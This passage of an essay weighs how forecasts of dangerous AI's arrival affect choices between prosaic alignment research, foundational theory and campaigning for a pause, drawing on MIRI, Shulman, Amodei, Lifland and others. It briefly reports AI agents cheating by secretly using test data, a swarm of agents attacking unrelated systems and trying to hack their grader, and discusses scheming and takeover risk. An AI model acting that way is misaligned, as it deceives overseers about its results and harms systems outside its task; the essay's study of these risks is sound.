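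In a made-up example, someone gives a 60% chance that today's methods will lead to dangerous AI before any others do. They think dangerous AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if today's methods get there first, and a 10% chance otherwise. This person should raise the 60% to 92% if they learn that dangerous AI will arrive by 2035, and lower it to 25% if they learn that it will arrive later.

Wentworth agreed that dates and architectures are correlated, but said that the architecture determines the date rather than the reverse. He thought people who forecast AI should try to predict the architecture directly. The rejoinder was that some evidence about dates doesn't come from beliefs about architecture. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to find methods that need less computing power. The delay itself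 would then change which architecture came first. (A brief shortage, like the one imagined for Cara, might not.)

The rejoinder seems right but may not matter much at the moment. Forecasts have shortened largely because current methods have worked so well, so anyone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 should also expect developers to build it with something close to those methods.

Knowing the architecture also doesn't settle which research to do. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, who works there, said that as he understood MIRI's view, the choice between deep learning and older approaches was never a crux for its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought alignment would be very hard even if people understood every part of the system, and deep learning produces systems that nobody understands. So dangerous AI's resemblance to today's models is a reason to do prosaic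 research only if that research can succeed.

### What if everyone agreed on the date?

People who agreed that dangerous AI would arrive in 2032 and use today's methods could still disagree about whether a technique that works on a weak AI will work on a much stronger one. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to generalise much more widely but its alignment doesn't, so the properties that made it safe break down.

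Some evidence suggests that techniques carry over to at least somewhat larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports training methods that reduced problems such as deception and flattery in small models and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all of those models were far weaker than the best in use, and Soares worries about a change in kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on AI that is weaker than humans, and that such AI often states its bad intentions openly or deceives people in obvious ways.

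Optimists can point out that critics have been wrong about neural networks before. One of Wentworth's readers recalled that some language researchers used to say neural networks were learning only the surface of language, with no progress on real understanding. The networks kept improving anyway. Clara Collier, who reviewed Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, suggested that models trained on human writing may absorb human values, but Sabien strongly disagrees.

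People could also disagree about whether theorists can make progress before very capable AI exists. Christiano thought that having such a system to study might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't show them what to do if they had no idea how to proceed without it. Wentworth tests his mathematics on simple simulations and an image generator. Someone who thinks that useful ideas come mainly from experiments on very capable AI will expect little from such work, even if that AI is decades away.

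Both questions depend on how hard alignment is. One measure of this is the time it would take to build AGI if humanity waited until it was more than 95% confident that the AGI was safe, divided by the time it will take on the current course. By one rough estimate, the large AI companies think this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.5, while many researchers at MIRI think it could well be 2 or more. People who agree that AGI is ten years away can therefore still disagree about how much more time is needed, since a ratio of 1.2 means two more years and a ratio of 2.5 means fifteen.

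The table shows the best plan for people who are confident in their views about research.

| What they believe | Dangerous AI in 5 years | Dangerous AI in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic methods will work on much stronger AI | Prosaic research | Prosaic research |
| They won't, and a theory would take 25 years | Delay AI | Foundational research |
| They won't, but a theory might take 3 years | Foundational research | Foundational research |

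Timelines change the plan only for someone who thinks a theory is both necessary and slow to develop, and even that person wouldn't turn to prosaic research because of a shorter timeline. Timelines matter more to people like Cara, who sees some hope in both prosaic and foundational research.

Adding delay as an option can also restart a dispute that a shared timeline had ended. When Cara and Dan both gave a 97% chance of early arrival, they both chose the prosaic programme. Suppose they could instead fund a campaign to halt AI development. It has a 10% chance of success, and success would give theorists the time and money to finish. For Dan, the campaign's chance of leading to a solution is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, twice the prosaic programme's 0.02, so he switches to the campaign. For Cara, it is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, far below the prosaic programme's 0.15, so she doesn't switch.

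### Why MIRI moved from research to advocacy

MIRI did roughly what Dan does in that example. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of agents, and from 2017 to 2020 on a new programme with more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent two years looking for alternatives, then made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. Its aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

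If timelines explained the change, it should have come when MIRI's timelines shortened, and they did shorten somewhat. MIRI says it already expected AI soon, but that the models OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023 led some staff to think AGI would need fewer new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was 9 years away. MIRI also became more doubtful that alignment research would have time to succeed unless governments slowed AI.

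But MIRI's main research programme had failed two years before ChatGPT came out. MIRI says it also shifted towards advocacy because politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Both reasons would have made advocacy look better relative to research even if MIRI's timelines had stayed the same. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all until it has found a way to make people more intelligent. A later date for AGI wouldn't change that by itself.

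Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the new priorities for reasons that did not require a different forecast for AGI. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and should produce technical work to support safety standards and persuade decision-makers at AI companies. She also doubted that campaigners would win substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI has gone further in the same direction since then. Its Agent Foundations researchers became a separate team in 2024. By late 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and supported only a small amount of alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis, and its latest posts are mostly policy memos and newsletters. Short timelines probably made MIRI's move from foundational research to advocacy more urgent, but someone more hopeful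 about prosaic methods could have responded to the same timelines with prosaic research.

### Can AI do the slow work itself?

All of this assumes that humans do the research. If AI could do the four serial chunks in Soares's model 25 times as fast as people can, those chunks would take one year instead of 25. If it could speed up only the parallel work, the serial chunks would still take 25 years, no matter how quickly it finished the other 900 person-years.

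So far, the clearest successes in alignment are in work that is easy to divide up. Chen and colleagues gave teams of five AI agents one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising methods for the same tests.

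The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

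The experiment worked because researchers could measure success. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests for them already existed, and they distinguish such failures from problems where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Even on these measurable failures, they caught agents cheating in 2.4% of runs, for instance by secretly using test data.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether experiments show that a new AI is safe to release. If developers train AIs to do research by rewarding work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

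Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people start with a 50% chance that an AI is scheming against them, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the studies are worthless, the chance of scheming is still about 5%. Treating the studies as independent would then understate the risk about fifty-fold, even if every study was done competently.

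Scientists in other fields often correct such errors by trying again. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people may not get a second try with alignment, because they might discover the error only by releasing a dangerous AI.

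Mathematical proof is different, because a computer can check every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without anyone having to trust Claude or read the whole proof.

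This helps foundational research, although many people assumed that deep theory would be the last thing AI could help with. Theorists can now give AI a precise conjecture and be sure of any proof that passes the check, so some of the work that Soares expected to take decades may go much faster.

But Bernhard Riemann had already stated what there was to prove. In alignment, finding the right statement is a large part of the problem. A computer could confirm that a system satisfies some definition of "doesn't deceive people", but it couldn't confirm that the definition captures what we mean by deception. The engineers could have proved that their radio signal had no correlation with the secrets and still lost the secrets to the spy. Tests for deception in prosaic research have the same weakness, since a model can score well on them and still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover.

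Wentworth expects human understanding to limit how much alignment research people can usefully hand over to AI. He compares people to a client who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help much, because the client doesn't understand the request. So he plans to keep working on foundations until very late, even if AI is coming soon, and to switch only when about 18 months remain. The agents' success without human ideas is some evidence against his view, though people had already chosen the tests that defined success.

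Another worry is that an AI able to invent the missing concepts might already be dangerous, or able to build something that is. People would then need to rely on it before they knew how to make it reliable. Someone who expects a long period in which AI is brilliant at research but still safe to use can be more relaxed about serial time than someone who expects that period to last a few weeks, even if the first person expects it to start in 2027 and the second in 2045. They disagree about takeoff speed, and about whether people can check the AI's answers before the period ends.

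## Does the case for a pause depend on timelines?

People who think alignment needs decades of theory have a reason to want AI delayed. Many others support or oppose a pause, and they often miss each other's points because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether a pause would ever do more good than harm, while others ask when it should begin or when people should start campaigning for it.

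Whether a pause is ever right depends on how dangerous AI is, what people would do with the extra time, and who would enforce the pause. In a 2023 debate about pausing, one opponent argued that any institution strong enough to enforce a global pause could turn into a permanent worldwide tyranny. That argument is no stronger or weaker if AI is due in 2058 rather than 2028.

People who want a pause to begin later usually want it to start when AI reaches a certain level of ability, such as doing most AI research, rather than in a particular year. A government could write that trigger into law without forecasting when AI will reach it. The date matters only if governments would react too slowly. For example, if a treaty takes two years to come into force and AI becomes dangerous six months after the trigger, somebody has to predict the trigger at least 18 months ahead.

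Timelines matter most for deciding when to campaign. Suppose a movement needs five years to win a pause. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance by 2038. On his forecast, a movement that starts today has a 20% chance of being too late, and each year of waiting adds roughly four percentage points. So even with a median twelve years away, someone who wants a pause has good reason to begin now. On the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, a five-year campaign would probably fail even if it started today, so campaigners who believe that forecast need something faster.

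### Elmore's case for ignoring timelines

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development until it is safe to continue. In her 2025 post against talking about timelines, she says she has known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, so changes in the forecasts don't affect what she should do. She argues that PauseAI's demand has been right since GPT-4 because it doesn't depend on exactly how advanced AI is. She thinks a plan that has to change with every new model is probably too fragile to be worth following.

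Elmore also complains that people drop good projects because the benefits would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker and worse. She says they forget that a project does good along the way. If a campaign would do 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth, and AI arrives after three years, the campaign still does 6 of the 10 units. She had her own organisation in mind. Some supporters thought that protests and local groups took too long to build and wanted to go viral on social media instead, but she says the protests attract attention online from the start.

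Several people replied that timelines affect how to campaign for a pause, even if they don't change the demand. One asked whether the current US administration would make the most important decisions, and whether the people making them would remember anything said in 2025. Another said that if AI arrives before January 2029, campaigners should learn to persuade Republicans, whereas after that the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency.

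A frightening accident might do more for a pause than years of protest if it happens while people can still stop AI, so campaigners need some idea of how soon to be ready for one. Timelines also affect how fast they should spend. A group with $10 million can spend it all by the end of 2028 or make it last until 2036, but if AI arrives in 2029, the second plan leaves most of the money unspent.

Elmore thinks trying to time a campaign this carefully is overcomplicated. She says an accident will help the cause mainly if people have already heard that a pause could prevent one, which is a reason to spread the idea now. She accepts that timelines can matter for individual careers. One person who mostly agreed with her said that the difference between five years and seven changes the politics but not the policies people need. Another thought that the difference between two, five and twenty years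 affects decisions, but that finer distinctions usually don't.

Elmore seems right that the demand for a pause doesn't depend on timelines, though her critics seem right that the campaign for one does. Someone can ask for the same pause in 2026 and 2036 while lobbying different politicians on a different budget. But her argument does need a fairly high estimate of the risk. She says the exact level hardly matters once it passes about 5%, and the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put it at about 0.1%. Someone with that estimate could accept the shortest timeline in the field and still not want a pause.

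### Does asking early spoil a later pause?

Shulman told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in July 2024 that he hadn't supported the best-known call for a pause, a March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He would have supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He objected to the letter's timing, because he expects a pause to do far more good once AI is automating AI research. By then, he thinks, progress will be very fast and AI will be powerful enough to try to take over, so having two years rather than two months for some piece of safety work could make an enormous difference. He also expects the evidence of danger to be much clearer by then, which would make politicians more willing to act.

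He worried that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, could prevent a later one. If only the companies most concerned about AI risk stopped, the least concerned would gain on them, and the same would happen between countries. The leaders would then have a smaller lead, and so less time to work on safety when it mattered. He also thought that asking for a pause would lose more political goodwill than other requests, such as government supervision of AI companies, and achieve less. He was more favourable to a binding agreement backed by all the great powers.

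Elmore replies that campaigners can't save up political influence and use it at the perfect moment. She says they have to start asking now to get a pause at any time, and that the idea becomes more popular as more people hear it. Others supported her by citing the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued in 2022 that American presidents tend to gain influence when they get their programmes through Congress, because people see that they can get things done. By that reasoning, winning a pause now would make it easier to win another.

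The evidence about presidents concerns winning, though, and a campaign that loses for several years gets no such boost. A pause that most people came to think was pointless might not help either. In a separate online discussion about pausing, one commenter was unsure whether COVID-19 had helped people prepare for the next pandemic, because it had advanced the science but had some bad effects on public attitudes. But one pause doesn't always rule out another. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and suspended such funding again in 2025, although a pandemic came between the two pauses.

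Katja Grace, who has run several of the large surveys of AI researchers, disputes a related fear in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). Some people around her treat the public as a wild god that would be risky to wake. She thinks involving ordinary people is not very dangerous, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

An early campaign for a pause could backfire by making a later pause less likely. Suppose a pause at Shulman's preferred moment would do five times as much good as a pause today, and a campaign today has a 10% chance of winning an immediate pause. The campaign is then worth running unless it lowers the chance of the later pause by more than two percentage points. Shulman's argument implies that it could easily do so, while Elmore expects the campaign to raise that chance. They could agree on when AI will automate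 research and still disagree about the campaign, because they have different views about how politics works.

Agreeing on a timeline would end the argument only if the timeline were so short that pausing early and pausing late would be the same. That may be close to happening. METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI, which is the kind of change Shulman was waiting for. Someone who opposed a pause for his reasons in 2024 could support one now, having changed their mind only about how advanced AI is.

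The objection that a company loses ground by pausing voluntarily also depends on what the company does next. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. This limits how much ground a cautious company could lose. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be easier to get from companies than a unilateral pause, since each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

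### What would extra time buy?

Like Shulman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thinks the value of a pause depends on what people would do during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

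Amodei's argument depends on what AI can do, not on the date. If models like today's had first appeared in 2040, then by the same reasoning, slowing down would have been pointless in 2037 and sensible in 2040. With a longer timeline, he would still have changed his mind, but later.

The argument that a pause would be more useful now than in 2023 assumes that researchers learn about alignment mainly by studying AI models, and many foundational researchers don't accept that. Wentworth's work on natural abstraction needs mathematics and some simple simulations, so extra years would have been useful to him in 2023. In Soares's model, each chunk of serial research takes 25 years whenever it starts, so a year's delay in 2023 would have given researchers as much time for serial work as a year's delay now.

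Suppose an experimentalist thinks a year's pause would have cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points in 2023 and would cut it by 5 points today. A theorist thinks it would cut the risk by 1 point whenever it happened. If a year's pause is justified when it cuts the risk by at least half a point, the theorist would have supported one in 2023 and the experimentalist would have opposed it, but both would support one now. Their positions don't depend on when they expect dangerous AI to arrive, as long as it arrives after the pause begins.

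The past three years give some support to Amodei. Chen and colleagues' agents, which found training methods that beat the best human ideas, were far beyond anything available in 2023. Wentworth and Lorell spent 2023 and 2024 mainly on one mathematical tool, so two more years at that pace might not have achieved much. But only a handful of people work on such theory, and a pause might have persuaded more to join them. A theory is also hard to judge by its progress halfway through, because it may have no practical use until it is finished.

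Learning from powerful models before pausing is also difficult because the greater capability that makes each generation more informative also makes it more dangerous. Amodei's plan works if there is a period in which models are advanced enough to be informative but still weak enough to control. Someone who expects that period to last a few weeks would rather stop too early than risk missing it.

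### When does delay lower the total risk?

Delay also leaves more time for other disasters that a well-aligned superintelligence might have prevented. It postpones the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases, and how much that matters is partly a question of values. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the danger from such disasters with the danger from AI itself, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

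A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, so it doesn't build up while people wait, and it may fall if they use the time to prepare.

Stephen McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He assumes that alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point a year, which would solve the problem in about 50 years. For the state risks, he uses Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* that nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, and that all natural risks together have a 1 in 10,000 chance. With the other state risks, the total is about 0.003 percentage points a year.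 A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese says that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years.

Other new technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, and McAleese adds two broader categories of human-made risk at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together the three risks come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive the risks from these technologies if it came first. If superintelligence came last, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI.

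So delay lowers total risk while AI risk is falling faster than the other risks are accumulating. McAleese leaves open which rate is larger, but his figures favour delay. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% adds about 0.08 percentage points a year, compared with the 1 point that alignment research removes. The two rates would be equal only if the whole 8% fell within the next eight years. He thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for comparing risks. That is true for asteroids but not for engineered pandemics, because if alignment research removes only 0.1 points a year, the two rates are almost equal.

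Delay also eventually stops being worthwhile if alignment research has diminishing returns. Suppose each year of research removes 2% of the remaining risk, which is 1 point in the first year and less every year after that. If the other technologies keep adding 0.08 points a year, delay is worthwhile for about 125 years. If the whole 8% falls within the next 20 years instead, those technologies add 0.4 points a year, but delay is still worthwhile throughout that period because research removes about 0.7 points even in the last year.

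The case for a pause depends little on when AI would otherwise arrive. If alignment progress is steady, an extra year removes one percentage point of risk whether superintelligence was due in 2028 or 2050. With diminishing returns, it removes about 0.9 points if the date was 2028 and 0.6 if it was 2050, both far more than 0.08. On Amodei's view of research, by contrast, an extra year helps most when models are advanced, whatever the date.

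The model also gives little support to short pauses. Under McAleese's assumptions, a two-year pause would lower the risk from about 46% today to 44%. Amodei thinks two years could transform the situation. Someone who agrees with McAleese about the pace of research has a strong reason to want a delay of decades but only a weak reason to spend much effort on a two-year one.

### Would AI catch up afterwards?

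A pause may delay dangerous AI by less time than the pause lasts. If companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, computing power accumulates, and developers can use all of it at once when the pause ends. People call this buildup a hardware overhang.

Suppose the computing power developers can afford doubles every year, and governments halt frontier training for three years. The first model after the pause can then use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without a pause, developers would also have reached that scale in three years, but they would have trained models with two and four times the computing power along the way. In this extreme case, the pause hardly delays the largest model and removes the chance to learn from the smaller ones.

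The table shows how far such a three-year pause would delay dangerous AI, depending on when that AI would otherwise have arrived.

| Dangerous AI would have arrived in | Delay if AI catches up completely | Delay if AI doesn't catch up at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10 years | None | 3 years |

The answer is probably somewhere in between, because developers also learn from training each model and would have missed three years of that. But if they catch up quickly, timelines matter a great deal for a pause of fixed length. A three-year halt should seem very useful to someone who expects dangerous AI next year and nearly useless to someone who expects it in ten years. This strengthens Shulman's case for waiting. It is much less of a problem for PauseAI, which wants a halt that lasts until AI is safe.

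Governments could also limit computing hardware. Shulman pointed out that the 2023 letter would have left everyone free to build more chip factories and data centres. In October 2023, Christiano wrote that a long, enforced global pause, including a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, would significantly reduce catastrophic risk if the world were united behind reducing it. He was less sure about a Western pause that covered only training, partly because AI might advance faster afterwards and catch up.

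McAleese has a different worry about cheap hardware, which is that more organisations could afford to build superintelligence, including small ones with no safety staff. Even if progress after the pause were no faster than before, many more groups could be competing, which would intensify the race and make an agreement harder to negotiate.

The opposite objection is that AI development might never recover from a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a blog post, argues that huge investment is driving current progress and that a pause would end it. Because investors are easily frightened, the post argues, the result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting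 for an extremely long time is low, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology.

An opponent of pausing can't rely fully on both the overhang and the winter. An overhang builds up only if companies keep buying chips they aren't allowed to use for training, and in a winter they stop buying them. Which one happens probably depends on what investors expect. A six-month halt with a fixed end would give companies little reason to cancel orders, but an indefinite halt might give them one.

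### Who holds which view?

If timelines determined people's views on a pause, those with short timelines would support one and those with long timelines would oppose it. The table classifies four people by what each said at a particular time. "Long" means a median forecast of 2040 or later.

| | Supports a pause | Opposes a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Eli Lifland, December 2026 | Dario Amodei, November 2026 |
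| Long timelines | Paul Christiano, October 2023, if the world could agree on it | Ege Erdil, November 2026 |

All four cells are filled. Lifland has a short timeline, given in the AI Futures Project's November forecast. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he says companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

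Amodei also expects powerful AI soon. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He does, however, want to slow its development.

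The supporter with long timelines is the least clear case. In 2023, Christiano gave a 40% chance that by 2040 AI could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star. He would have supported a pause only if the world were more united than he thought it was. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, signed the open letter in March 2023, a year after offering to bet $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029. But he said then that his immediate worry was unreliable AI in wide use, not superintelligence, so his support for a pause didn't depend on expecting transformative AI soon.

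Four people are too few to show how common each combination is. Support for a pause might still be much more common among people with short timelines, and finding out would require a survey covering both. Elmore, who supports a pause, wouldn't fit in the table because she declines to endorse any timeline.

Of the four, Erdil seems the most likely to change his mind if his timeline changed, because he objects that it is too early for a pause. But despite his late median, he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and many people who want a pause would consider that reason enough to start one now.

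## Why do people with short timelines disagree about slowing down?

Lifland and Amodei both expect very powerful AI soon, but Lifland wants to pause its development and Amodei doesn't. They and several others argued about this in public between September and December 2026. If strategy followed mainly from timelines, people with such similar timelines should have wanted roughly the same thing.

### How close are their timelines?

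The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, and it would fully automate AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could do nearly all white-collar work. The group's 35–65% forecast for before 2028 was for TED-AI.

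Lifland and colleagues all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending the trend in how much people say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

| | Forecast | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR probably in 2027 | Pause now, then negotiate an international deal |
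| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | AI takeover possible within 6–12 months | Pause until alignment and security are much better |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 somewhat less likely than not | Gain more time before superintelligence |
| Amodei | AI agents may be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months | Slow down without pausing |

These forecasts are for different events, so the test isn't perfect. A swarm of agents could seize the internet without being better than people at AI research, and Amodei could believe his warning while expecting a SAR later than Lifland does. But Amodei also thinks AI may be able "in the near future" to build its own successors without human help, which is close to what a SAR would do. The gap between his timeline and Lifland's is probably small compared with the 20 years between Kokotajlo's old median and the expert panel's.

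The remaining differences in timelines don't match the differences in policy either. Mowshowitz is less confident than Lifland that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, and worries that some people now treat that as the baseline. He still thinks nobody has a plan that would make it likely to go well if it did arrive then. Christiano fits the timeline explanation better, because his forecast has shortened since 2023 and he no longer makes a pause conditional on a united world.

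Different expectations about takeoff speed don't seem to explain the disagreement about slowing down, though Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that they explain most of the disagreement about risk among people with short timelines. One of Amodei's main reasons for slowing down is that AI is already speeding up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

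### What does Amodei want?

Amodei's second reason, given in his September essay, concerns alignment rather than speed. In what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the system grading them. The attacks did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

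Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way. Amodei considers the evaluators' access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for other companies.

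Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help where competition makes cooperation legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The United States would keep restricting exports to China while it negotiated.

According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that evening, though Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. In a reply that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, but he didn't say how much it would slow down.

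That was easier to agree to than a number. Altman described to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to back one of them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the basic problem is that nobody knows what pacing means. He prefers pacing to a pause because a country that stops may have to restart from a worse position, whereas pacing lets it speed up or slow down depending on how well its institutions are coping. But he warns that if nobody works out the details, politicians will turn to a flawed version.

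Amodei gave more details on 30 November, asking for laws based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier more generally. The speed limit is the most specific. For the first 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, it couldn't use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei suggests this waiting period instead of a ban on all recursive self-improvement, which would forbid a lot of harmless work, since AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make their chips more efficient.

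Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow. The rule covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic's safety researchers could apparently use the new model from the first day.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Lifland and his colleagues put the waiting period into their model of AI progress. They generously assumed that, starting in January 2027, companies would apply it to every improvement in an AI model, however small. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model of AI progress to estimate the effect on superintelligence as well, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

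| Length of wait | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The figures for SAR and TED-AI are medians, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of a new model by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland estimates that this delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind his estimate understates the effect a little.

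The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep working while they wait, with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose the older model lets a company do research at twice the human pace, and the new one at three times. In 60 days with the older model, the company does 120 days' worth of research instead of 180. It then needs 20 days at the faster pace to make up the missing 60 days' worth. Each 60-day wait therefore sets the company back by 20 days, and the total delay depends on how many new models it trains on the way to the milestone.

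Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, did a simpler calculation and was appalled by the answer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of Claude would be enough to put AI beyond anyone's power to stop, and that research would halt completely during each wait. Waiting 14 days each time would then cause a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considered both assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half his figure.

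On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. That is roughly the "extra year or two" in which Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is only about a third of a year. So even people who accept Amodei's view of how much time alignment needs have reason to think his waiting period is too short, unless the agency in charge greatly lengthens it.

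Lifland nevertheless likes the idea. He calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants something longer, and he thinks the 14-day experiment is useful practice.

### Pause first or slow down first?

On 1 December, Lifland described what his group would do instead. American companies would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the US looked for ways to slow China down too.

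That fallback is fairly close to Amodei's plan. Both want to stay ahead of China if there is no deal, and Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They mainly disagree about whether to try for something much more ambitious first.

### How many years does alignment need?

Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that an extra year or two would help a lot. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the safety research.

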